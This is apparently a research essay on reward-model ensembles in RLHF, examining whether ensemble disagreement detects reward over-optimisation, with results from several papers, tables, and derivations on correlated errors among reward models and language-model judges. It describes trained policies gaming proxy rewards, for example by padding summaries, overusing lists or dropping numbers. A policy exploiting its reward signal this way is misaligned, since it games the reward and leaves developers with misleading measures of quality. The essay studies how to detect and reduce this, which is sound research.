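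Each method gives a response a range of plausible rewards, namely its estimate plus or minus a multiple of the uncertainty. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two responses don't overlap. Let T and F be the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF the numbers of those that are confident. The paper's ranking score is

CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T).

The Bayesian head performed best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small heads on one of the three training datasets. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

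A high ranking score doesn't guarantee a good detector of over-optimisation. Suppose a reward model gets 100 of 110 comparisons right. If it is confident about 40 of the correct predictions and 2 of the 10 incorrect ones, its score is 0.33. If it is confident about 70 of the correct predictions and 5 of the incorrect ones, its score rises to 0.52, although it is now confident about half of its mistakes instead of a fifth. This may be acceptable when choosing data to label, but optimisation can exploit confident mistakes without raising disagreement. The paper also deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning, to assess the quality of the estimates without the complications of a training run.

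### Penalising disagreement during optimisation

Coste and colleagues did optimise against their ensembles. Besides the plain mean, they tried two cautious rules for combining the scores R₁ to R₅ of five reward models:

- worst-case optimisation uses the minimum score, and
- uncertainty-weighted optimisation uses the mean − λ × the variance, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

The worst-case rule protects against any bad response as long as at least one member scores it correctly. The uncertainty-weighted rule also lowers the reward for responses the members disagree on, but it uses every member's score. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and most experiments used proxies with 44 million.

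The researchers tested best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. With clean labels, gold reward under all three rules ended about 30% higher than the average for single reward models. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the improvement was about 75%. With noisy labels, gold reward peaked and then fell under the plain mean, but it did not fall under either cautious rule.

In PPO without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) prevented it with no noticeable drawback, and gold reward stayed stable when the researchers extended the run from 3,000 steps to 10,000. With a single reward model, they needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, and the policy ended with much lower gold reward.

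In one pair of sample responses, the variance penalty made the writing more fluent but the facts less accurate. The prompt asked for the airport closest to Seattle. The policy trained with PPO on a single reward model repeated that the airport "is a major hub" until it ran out of space. The policy trained with the variance penalty wrote a varied paragraph, but it put the airport about 70 miles east of the city. The airport is about 14 miles to the south, and the repetitive response had put it 10 miles away. This is only one example, but a reward model with 44 million parameters is unlikely to encode the distance, and disagreement among five of them won't reveal an error that none of them can detect.

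Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They treat the reward for a response as a random quantity r, let an adversary shift its distribution towards low values, and charge the adversary for the KL divergence of the shift. The worst case is then

−β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where β is the price per nat. If β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything and the result is the mean. If β is close to zero, the result is the minimum. If r is normally distributed, the result is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β).

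For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty in training, which makes their penalty far heavier than those used in practice. With the KL coefficient of 0.01 from Coste and colleagues, λ would be 50, whereas Coste and colleagues used 0.5 for best-of-n. Response B in the earlier example has a mean of 1.52, a variance of 1.18 and a lowest score of 0.1. With λ = 50, its reward would be about −58, far below any member's score. The exact formula gives 0.12, just above the lowest score.

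This does not refute the theory, which allows a different β for the adversary, but the developer must then choose how cautious to be. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked well. The derivation comes with no experiments, and it carries an explicit caveat that a variance penalty helps only if the variance follows the reward model's true uncertainty.

### Why better results don't prove detection

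An ensemble can raise gold reward even if its disagreement is useless as a warning. Suppose each of five reward models scores a response as its gold reward plus an independent error, and that gold rewards and errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The winner of a best-of-n selection has an expected score c standard deviations above the average, where c depends only on n. If the selection uses one model's score, the winner's expected gold reward is c/√2, or 0.71c. If it uses the mean of all five scores, the error variance falls to 0.2 and the expected gold reward rises to c/√1.2, or 0.91c, which is 29% higher.

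Disagreement contains no information about the gap in this example, because the gap is the average of the five errors, and the spread of independent normal errors with equal variance is statistically independent of their average. A plot of disagreement against the gap would show no pattern, and penalising disagreement would only add noise to the selection. So when Coste and colleagues report higher gold reward with an ensemble than with a single reward model, they show that ensembles mitigate over-optimisation, but not that disagreement detects it. The same applies to Ahmed and colleagues, who did not test a plain mean.

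Disagreement becomes informative when some responses are harder to score than others. Suppose the members' errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on familiar responses and 2 on strange ones. A strange response is then much more likely to reach the top of the ranking through an error in its favour, so the top responses with a wider spread of scores tend to have a larger gap. The weak correlations from 2022 may therefore understate how well disagreement tracks the gap when a policy is optimised against the ensemble itself, because such a policy may produce a wider mixture of familiar and strange responses than that dataset contained.

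The comparison that isolates the value of disagreement is between the plain mean and a penalised mean of the same ensemble, since averaging helps both equally. Coste and colleagues report how often each rule's response had a higher gold score than the response from a single reward model, in per cent, with a quarter of the labels flipped:

| Method | Size of each reward model | Plain mean | Mean with variance penalty |
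|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7 ± 1.4 | 61.3 ± 1.4 |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8 ± 1.3 | 58.2 ± 1.0 |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3 ± 1.0 | 73.8 ± 0.8 |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8 ± 3.4 | 59.0 ± 3.7 |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2 ± 3.5 | 63.1 ± 3.2 |

The ± figures are standard deviations across the five single reward models used as opponents, so they aren't error bars on the difference between the two rules.

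The best-of-n rows are the cleaner test. The formula for KL divergence holds whatever score is used to rank the responses, so the two rules move equally far from the SFT model at the same n. The penalty can only help by reordering responses to the same prompt, so this is an indirect version of the within-prompt ranking test. The penalty gained 3.6 percentage points for the weakest reward models and 1.5 or less for the others.

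With 44-million-parameter reward models, the plain mean and the penalty have almost the same win rate, even though average gold reward had started to fall under the mean and not under the penalty. This may be because a win rate counts every loss equally, while an average is sensitive to very bad responses. If so, the penalty was removing a small number of gross failures and doing little to improve the ranking of the other responses. That would still be useful to a developer, who mainly wants a warning about gross failures.

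The gain from the penalty was larger in PPO, about 7 to 8 points, but it is harder to interpret. Disagreement tends to grow as the policy moves away from the SFT model, so penalising it also discourages movement, much as a KL penalty does. In the PPO runs with noisy labels and 44-million-parameter reward models, the plain mean needed a KL penalty of 0.1 for its best final result, while the variance-penalised mean needed only 0.01. The variance penalty may therefore have partly substituted for the KL penalty. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the gold reward of the two policies at the same KL divergence, with the KL penalty tuned separately for each.

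Other comparisons of this kind gave mixed results. The summarisation result from Zhai and colleagues favours a penalty, though a milder form of the same objection applies to it. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between ways of combining scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found no rule that clearly beat the plain mean when five evaluators chose among 32 answers to school-level maths problems. The case for averaging several reward models is strong, but the case for also penalising their disagreement is weaker and depends mostly on PPO runs with small reward models.

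### Disagreement during a training run

Coste and colleagues also plotted the variance among their 44-million-parameter reward models against PPO training progress, but not against the proxy–gold gap. When the policy trained on the plain mean of the models' scores, variance grew almost threefold with clean labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy ones.

Variance was much higher from the start with noisy labels. This is some evidence that disagreement provides information that KL divergence doesn't, since KL divergence starts at zero in both runs and so can't distinguish the worse reward models from the better ones then. But a developer who watched for a proportional rise in variance would have received a slightly stronger warning in the run with clean labels. To use the level of variance instead, she would need to know what is normal for her own ensemble, and two conditions are too few to establish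 that.

When the policy trained on the variance-penalised reward with noisy labels, variance rose by only about 20%. The authors take this as a hint that the penalty stops the policy from exploiting individual reward models. That may be true, but variance under the penalty would also stay low if the policy were exploiting errors that all five members shared. Once developers put disagreement into the reward, low disagreement is partly a result of training, so it is weaker evidence that the policy is healthy.

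The most direct test comes from *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), which introduced the AdvPO training method. The researchers used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy against a 7-billion-parameter proxy, on a dataset of assistant dialogues and another of Reddit posts to summarise. Every 10 steps they saved responses and recorded the proxy reward, the gold reward from a 13-billion-parameter model, and several measures of uncertainty. They then plotted each measure against the difference between proxy and gold reward.

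Two of the measures were ensemble variances, one from three 7-billion-parameter reward models and the other from three 3-billion-parameter ones. The paper included the larger ensemble for completeness, but its discussion focuses on the smaller one, which needs about as much memory as a single 7-billion-parameter model. On the summarisation data, the smaller ensemble's variance did not rise steadily as the proxy–gold gap widened, even with five members. On the dialogue data, its variance followed the gap better, but less closely than an estimate computed from the proxy's own embeddings.

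The authors think the 3-billion-parameter models were too weak to learn the preferences well. Another possible reason is that the ensemble did not include the proxy that drove the training. The proxy was a 7-billion-parameter model, while the smaller models in the ensemble were built on an independent reproduction of LLaMA. The ensemble's variance measured how much those smaller models disagreed, but the gap measured the proxy's error. A response could exploit a quirk of the proxy without causing any disagreement in the ensemble. A fairer test of ensemble disagreement would optimise the policy against the ensemble's mean.

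The study's final comparisons, which used reward models trained on real human preferences, gave a similar result. GPT-4 and human labellers compared the resulting policies. On summarisation, AdvPO's responses won 75% of comparisons with standard PPO and lost 18%. Against a policy trained on the smaller ensemble with a variance penalty, they won 77% and lost 20%, so the margin was 57 points in both cases. On dialogue, the margins were 11 points over standard PPO and 12.5 over the ensemble policy. The penalised ensemble therefore seems to have been no better than a single 7-billion-parameter reward model with no disagreement penalty, although this comparison is indirect and the ensemble's members were smaller.

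Neither set of plots settles whether disagreement gives an early warning. The smaller ensemble's variance on summarisation has no steady trend from which to set a threshold, and even the step count would probably have tracked the proxy–gold gap better. Elsewhere disagreement does grow during training, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models' rankings of responses agree less as RLHF proceeds. But none of this work set a threshold on some runs and tested it on others, or measured how often disagreement also grows in runs where gold reward never falls.

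No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to plot ensemble disagreement against gold reward through a training run on models of current scale, although such a plot could easily be in the appendix of a paper about something else. Recent papers mostly treat ensembles as a way to make training more conservative. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes them this way and gives the resources needed to train and run several reward models as their main drawback.

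A test with larger models would not require a new training run, because Aouad and colleagues have already scored thousands of responses per prompt with their large gold model. Researchers could score the same responses with five of the proxies and, within each prompt, correlate disagreement with the proxy–gold gap among responses with similar proxy rewards and lengths. They could also fix n and check whether disagreement is higher for ensembles trained on less data. This would cover two of the three tests for a detector, at a larger scale than the published experiments on disagreement.

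## Why reward models that share pretraining fail together

Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble's disagreement predicted error poorly because every member had started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this in 2023. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five separate pretraining runs of T5, then compared reward models that shared a run with ones that didn't. Separate pretraining exposed more of the errors that optimisation exploits, but the policies still learned some bad behaviours that reward models from all five runs scored highly.

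### Similar accuracy, different choices

The experiments covered three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing factually consistent summaries of news articles. The reward models for the first two tasks learned from human preferences, while those for news summaries learned from labels showing whether one text follows from another.

The 25 reward models for each task had nearly equal accuracy on held-out data, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would have thought them interchangeable. At 3 billion parameters, their average accuracy was 71.4% on Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on dialogue (standard deviation 0.6 points).

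The differences appeared once the researchers used the models to select responses. Each reward model ranked n responses to a prompt, and the other reward models then scored its top choice. These are the average scores for Reddit summaries at n = 64:

| Size of reward models | One random summary | Top choice, scored by the ranker itself | Scored by models from the same pretraining run | Scored by models from other pretraining runs |
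|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.60 | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| 770 million | 0.79 | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| 3 billion | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

A ranker tends to overrate its own top choices, and a second reward model reveals this only if it doesn't make the same error. At 3 billion parameters, models from other pretraining runs scored the top choices 0.53 points lower than the ranker did, but models from the ranker's own run scored them only 0.25 points lower. Models from the same run therefore revealed about half as much overrating at this size, and less than a third as much at the two smaller sizes.

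The paper stresses that the gap between the last two columns doesn't disappear with scale, which is true up to 3 billion parameters. On dialogue at n = 32, though, the gap shrank as model size increased, from 0.23 points to 0.17 and then 0.13. Three sizes of T5 are too few to predict the gap for current models. The last column also doesn't measure true quality, since all 25 models learned from the same labels.

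The reward models also often disagreed about which summary was best. Two 3-billion-parameter models from the same pretraining run picked the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases, compared with 26% for two models from different runs. Even the models from different runs agreed far more often than the 1.6% expected by chance.

The drop in rank correlation during RLHF also suggests this. On Reddit summaries, the drop was largest when the KL penalty was weak, and correlations were lower between models from different pretraining runs. The scores in the table are better evidence, though, because they come from best-of-n, where the policy doesn't change, so its responses can't become harder to tell apart.

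### What separate pretraining adds to an ensemble

The researchers judged the ensembles with a larger T5 reward model as the gold model, counting how often it scored a selected response above one from the SFT model. On Reddit summaries at n = 64, the win rate was 85.3% with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, 87.3% with the mean of a finetune ensemble and 90.0% with the mean of a pretrain ensemble. Separate pretraining more than doubled the gain from using five models. It mattered less on dialogue at n = 32, where the three win rates were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%, so most of the gain came from averaging.

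The rule for combining scores made little difference. For the 3-billion-parameter pretrain ensemble on Reddit summaries, the win rate was 90.0% with the mean, 89.5% with the mean minus the standard deviation, 88.9% with the median and 88.3% with the minimum. On dialogue, subtracting the standard deviation lowered the pretrain ensemble's win rate to 79.7%, slightly below that of the finetune ensemble with the plain mean. On Reddit summaries, subtracting it raised the smallest pretrain ensemble's win rate from 72.1% to 73.1%. Most of the benefit of separate pretraining was therefore available without measuring disagreement.

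RLHF moved the policy much further from the SFT model than best-of-n did, so over-optimisation was easier to see. On Reddit summaries with 770-million-parameter reward models, lowering the KL penalty coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01 reduced gold reward from 1.51 to 1.43 with a single reward model and from 1.66 to 1.56 with the finetune ensemble's mean. The same change raised gold reward from 1.85 to 2.04 with the pretrain ensemble's mean. With 220-million-parameter reward models, however, gold reward fell with the pretrain ensemble too.

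These results may be too favourable, because the gold model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies. To check, the researchers prompted PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on that data, to compare responses. Its comparisons showed more over-optimisation in the RLHF runs than the gold model's scores had, evidently because the gold model shared some of the proxies' errors. Ensembles still beat single reward models in these comparisons.

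### Five habits that ensembles did not prevent

The researchers then found five ways in which the trained policies' responses differed sharply from both the SFT model's responses and the preference data. Using 770-million-parameter reward models, they tracked these differences in policies trained against the mean of a pretrain ensemble and against its individual members.

| Task | Feature | In the preference data | After RLHF |
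|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Answers written as lists | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers | About 50% |
| Reddit summaries | Length | Preferred summaries slightly longer | About twice as long |
| Reddit summaries | Longest string copied from the post | Preferred summaries copy slightly more | About twice as long |
| News summaries | Length | No preference data | Much shorter |
| News summaries | Numbers in the text | No preference data | Far fewer |

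A summary can more easily be factually consistent if it leaves out numbers. For example, one article in the dataset gives the ages of four brothers accused of fraud, and a summary that omits the ages can't get them wrong. On this summarisation task, ensembles improved little on single reward models, and pretrain ensembles were hardly better than finetune ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that optimising for factuality alone let every model reward the same simple strategy of saying less.

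Lists were the least uniform of the five habits. The paper reports that they reached about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members, so disagreement might have given some warning. Length is a clearer case of failure, because the policies trained against each member and against the ensemble all wrote longer and longer Reddit summaries. When every member's score rises with length, there is little disagreement to detect.

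### Where the common errors come from

Pretraining largely determines what a reward model's embedding represents. Suppose the embedding represents enthusiasm clearly and factual accuracy only faintly. Fine-tuning can then improve the reward model's predictions quickly by giving weight to enthusiasm, whereas learning to use factual accuracy would require larger changes throughout the network. The same is true of every reward model fine-tuned from that network, whatever its seed.

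More recent evidence shows that this influence is long-lasting. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models, each built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The models scored single-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "friends". Earlier work by the same lead author included two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama preferred variants of "Freedom".

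Gemma and Llama showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words before any reward training. The difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data and varied its source and amount. An ensemble built entirely on Llama would share Llama's bias and show no disagreement about it, while disagreement in a mixed ensemble would reveal it. However, one-word answers are a narrow test and reveal little about how much of the error on full-length responses comes from the base model.

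Pretraining has a strong influence on reward models partly because preference data leaves much of their behaviour undetermined. Eisenstein and colleagues describe reward models as underspecified, meaning that several models can do equally well on held-out data and still behave differently on new kinds of input. For example, if the preferred summary in every comparison is both more complete and longer, a model that rewards completeness and a model that rewards length will be equally accurate. Their scores diverge only when a policy starts to pad its summaries.

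Reward models in an ensemble fail together when something leads all of them to the same wrong rule, and a shared pretrained network can do that. Underspecification alone doesn't cause this. If some members learned to reward completeness and others learned to reward length, they would disagree about padded summaries, and that disagreement would be a good detector. Separate pretraining makes the members more likely to learn different rules, which turns some of the hidden error into visible disagreement. Collecting comparisons between padded and complete summaries would address the problem more directly, but the developer would have to know about it first.

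Once all the members have learned the same rule, they extrapolate it in the same way. Suppose five members add 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05 and 1.1 points for each standard deviation by which a summary exceeds the average length. The training data contains few summaries more than 2 standard deviations above the average, and beyond that point extra length makes a summary worse. At 2 standard deviations, the members' mean bonus is 2 points and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.14. At 6 standard deviations, the mean bonus is 6 points and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.42. Disagreement triples, but subtracting it from the mean still leaves a bonus of 5.58 points for a summary that is far too long.

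Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier research that similarly found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where a model is close to switching its answer, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation moves the policy's responses far from the training data, where separate pretraining helps only if it has led the ensemble members to learn different rules.

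Ensembling helps even less with biases in the labels, such as a preference for length, because every member that fits the labels well learns them. The T5 experiments suggest that this happened. The reward models for both summarisation tasks came from the same pretrained networks, but optimisation made Reddit summaries longer and news summaries shorter, so the direction must have come from each task's labels. Lists are harder to explain this way, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Annotators might still have preferred lists for some kinds of question and not others, or the reward models might associate lists with something else that annotators liked.

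Length bias also appears across current model families. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes it as a tendency to score long responses highly regardless of how helpful they are. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured the rank correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 and found 0.27 for a Skywork reward model built on Llama and 0.30 for one built on Qwen, with overlapping confidence intervals. Longer responses are sometimes better, so these correlations are not entirely error, but they differed little between the two base models.

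Developers need different labels to remove a bias in the existing ones, but new labels from the same annotators under the same instructions may well repeat it. Training each ensemble member on a different sample of the existing comparisons doesn't remove the bias either.

The five T5 pretraining runs also shared an architecture, a training objective and a web corpus, though each used a different sample of that corpus. All five models probably learned the patterns that appear consistently across it. Models from different companies differ in more ways, so they might share fewer errors.

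### Models from different companies

Most of the evidence on shared errors concerns language models that answer questions or judge other models' responses when prompted. Reward models start from the same kinds of pretrained model but then learn from preference data, which could make their errors more or less alike.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 60% and 33%.

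The paper also used regression to separate the effects of company, architecture and accuracy. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by about 5 points. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, while the same increase in accuracy added 13.5. Choosing models from different companies therefore reduces shared errors somewhat, but choosing the most accurate model from each can cancel the benefit.

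Similarity also rises with capability among models from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions. Its similarity measure takes the probability that two models give the same answer, subtracts the probability expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divides the difference by its largest possible value. A score of 0 means no more agreement than independence would produce, and 1 is the maximum. The paper sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups. Harder questions showed only slightly more similarity than easy ones, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

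Goel and colleagues also found that judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). If reward models behave like these judges, an ensemble built on the same base model as the policy will tend to miss the mistakes the policy is most likely to make.

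Two studies from 2026 measured how much judges' errors overlap. Both converted the average correlation between errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) for a panel of k. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. On 1,000 response pairs from RewardBench, a task much closer to reward modelling, the correlation was 0.44 and the equivalent number was 2.0.

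Agreement among these judges was weak evidence that they were right. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the sentence items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Kohli's tests suggest that item difficulty accounts for only a small part of this gap. Model family also mattered little on the sentence task, where correlations were only 0.05 higher within families than between them. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On RewardBench, the difference between same-family and cross-family correlations was about twice as large.

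*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on 400 RewardBench pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The errors of five much weaker open models had a correlation of 0.20.

Some of that 0.56 may reflect mistakes in the benchmark. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong, so accurate judges appear to err together. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and the judges otherwise err independently on 5% of pairs. They would appear about 92% accurate, and their measured errors would have a correlation of 0.33. For judges that err on a third of pairs, the same faulty labels would produce a correlation below 0.02. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels hardly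 changed the correlation among their open models, but that doesn't rule out a large effect on the frontier models. On a second dataset, about safety, the frontier judges were only 71% accurate and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. They may share a blind spot, or they may share a standard that differs from the annotators'.

The same study includes a small counterpart to the finetune ensemble. Two Qwen judges that differed only in training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second one to the panel added the equivalent of only 0.11 independent judges. Mixing strong and weak models did much better on this measure. The error correlation between frontier and open judges was only 0.07, and adding five open judges to six frontier ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But low correlation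 doesn't make a judge informative, since a coin flip is also independent of a frontier model's errors. Disagreement between strong and weak judges may mostly reflect the weak judges' mistakes, so a high equivalent number is not enough for detecting over-optimisation.

These measures are also all computed from pairs of models, but the most concerning errors are those that every member makes. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that pairwise correlations can't determine how often this happens. For example, suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and their errors are uncorrelated in every pair. If the errors are fully independent, all three models are wrong on an eighth of the questions. But the errors are also uncorrelated in every pair if all three models are wrong on a quarter of the questions and a different model is wrong alone on each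 remaining quarter. In that case, all three fail together twice as often as they would if their errors were independent.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on maths problems, and all of them failed on 17 of 330 (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted 2.1%. The counts are small, and the confidence interval for the 5.2% is 3.0% to 8.1%. On a set of multiple-choice graduate-level science questions, there was no question on which every model chose a wrong option, but when the models had to write their own answers to 79 of these questions, all of them failed on 10. These counts don't show how often all the models would have endorsed the same mistake, because they include questions on which the models gave different wrong answers, which an ensemble would register as disagreement.

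Numerical estimates are a closer analogy to reward scores because their errors have a size and a direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Their errors on the same question usually went in the same direction, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 on the measures least affected by extreme values. Models from the same family did not make detectably more similar errors than models from different families. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes did.

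So a developer shouldn't assume that reward models from different companies make different errors. She can measure how much their errors overlap on responses of known quality, but even a low correlation may be misleading, because optimisation favours responses that the whole ensemble overrates. These can be rare in the test set but common in the policy's output after training. Afrin and Shihab similarly argue that varying the seeds or models does not guarantee variety in the errors that optimisation reaches. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, for instance, a model trained against evaluators from four families settled on reasoning patterns that led to wrong answers but that most of the evaluators endorsed.

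## The error that disagreement cannot measure

Disagreement measures how far reward models differ from one another, but optimisation exploits the error that remains in their average score. Afrin and Shihab showed that if two ensembles have equally accurate members, the one whose members make more similar errors has a less accurate average and less disagreement.

### Splitting the error in two

Take one prompt and put the scores of J reward models on a common scale. Member j's score for a response is

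r_j = q + b_j + e_j,

where q is the response's true quality, b_j is the member's constant offset for that prompt, and e_j is an error that varies between responses. The errors average zero over the candidate responses, because the offset absorbs their mean. Suppose every member's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ.

The ensemble's mean score contains the mean of the members' errors, ē. Its variance is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

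Var(ē) = (Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²) / J² = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Disagreement is the variance of the members' scores for one response. True quality is the same in every score, so it cancels when the mean is subtracted. If the members have the same offset, that cancels too. Disagreement is then the average of the squared errors minus ē², and its expected value is σ² − Var(ē), or

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The two quantities add up to σ². Each member's error variance therefore divides into a part that survives averaging and a part that appears as disagreement. For five members with σ = 1, the split is as follows:

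| Error correlation ρ | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Effective number of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 2.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.09 |

The mean of the last ensemble is hardly more accurate than a single member's score, but a developer who judged these four ensembles by their disagreement would trust that one most.

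The effective number of members, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), is the number of independent members whose mean would have the same error variance, the same measure as the equivalent number of independent judges. As J grows, it approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of members is equivalent to only 1.67 independent ones, and the first five already provide 1.47. Kohli observed the same levelling off in the panel of nine language-model judges. Five judges were equivalent to 1.96 independent ones on average, and all nine to only 2.18. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when they could use the correct answers.

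A similar split holds for each response, with no assumptions about correlation. The squared error of the mean equals the members' average squared error minus their disagreement, an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1995 and *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) also gives. Suppose two members give a response scores of 3 and 1. If the true quality is 2, the members' average squared error is 1 and the mean's is 0. If the true quality is 0, those errors are 5 and 4. Disagreement is 1 in both cases because it measures how much error averaging removed, a point that *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) also makes about forecasting ensembles. A policy exploits the error that remains after averaging, which disagreement does not measure.

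### Why scores alone cannot reveal shared error

No other statistic computed from the scores can measure the shared error either. Afrin and Shihab's proof takes only a few lines. Let h be any function of the prompt and response that averages zero over the candidates. Add h to the true quality of each response, and subtract it from every member's error. Member j's score becomes

(q + h) + b_j + (e_j − h) = q + b_j + e_j,

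which is the score it gave before. Disagreement, the minimum and the rank correlations all stay the same too, but the mean error has changed from ē to ē − h. The same scores are therefore compatible with very different shared errors.

For example, suppose every reward model scores long summaries highly. Longer summaries may really be better, or every model may be overrating them. The scores would be identical in both cases, and adding a hundred more reward models that also favour length would not help to tell the two cases apart.

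Like its scores, a response's length and embedding don't change when h is added to its true quality. Such measurements can warn of shared error only if they correlate with it, and developers need outside evidence of quality to check whether they do. Without that evidence, developers have to rely on assumptions. Afrin and Shihab point to CARE, a method that separates quality from biases shared by several judges without gold labels, but only if the scores have the structure it assumes.

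An experiment on simulated surveys shows that a large error can leave disagreement unaffected. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) used six language models to predict how people in 12 countries had answered 60 survey questions. Of the error variance, 58% was common to all six models. Zerhoudi estimated the average bias for each answer option from seven of the countries, then subtracted it from the predictions for the other five. The mean error fell from 19.4 percentage points to 12.9, but the models' disagreement didn't change, because the correction subtracted the same amount from every model's prediction.

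### How search finds the largest errors

Optimisation exploits unusually large errors, so the error on a typical response understates the risk. In best-of-n selection, the ensemble can overstate the chosen response's reward by at most the largest mean error among the candidates, apart from the prompt's offset, which doesn't affect the choice.

Afrin and Shihab bound the expected size of this largest error. They assume that the mean errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with some variance v. The exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of all K errors. For any positive number λ, this gives

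E[largest ē] ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2.

The right side is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / v), which gives

E[largest ē] ≤ √(2v log K).

For K = 64 candidates and an ensemble of five members, the bound is about 1.29 if the members' errors are uncorrelated (v = 0.20) and 2.38 if their correlation is 0.6 (v = 0.68). With uncorrelated errors, the bound would reach 2.38 only after about 1.4 million candidates.

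The bound is loose, partly because the response with the highest score is rarely the one with the largest error. If gold rewards and errors are independent and normal, and gold rewards have variance 1, the expected overstatement at K = 64 is 0.43 for v = 0.20 and 1.23 for v = 0.68. Shared error therefore nearly triples the overstatement, but it lowers the selected response's expected gold reward by only about 15%, from 2.14 to 1.81. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and K under the same assumptions, and the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound.

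Gold reward keeps rising with K in this example because independent normal errors cause only regressional Goodhart. Such errors can't explain why gold reward peaks and then falls in real experiments.

The assumption about large errors may also fail. A statistical model that Chen fitted to the correlation between every pair of language models still predicted fewer than half of the maths problems on which the whole pool failed. Those were right-or-wrong answers, not reward scores, but if reward errors behave similarly, estimating v from their covariance would make the bound too low.

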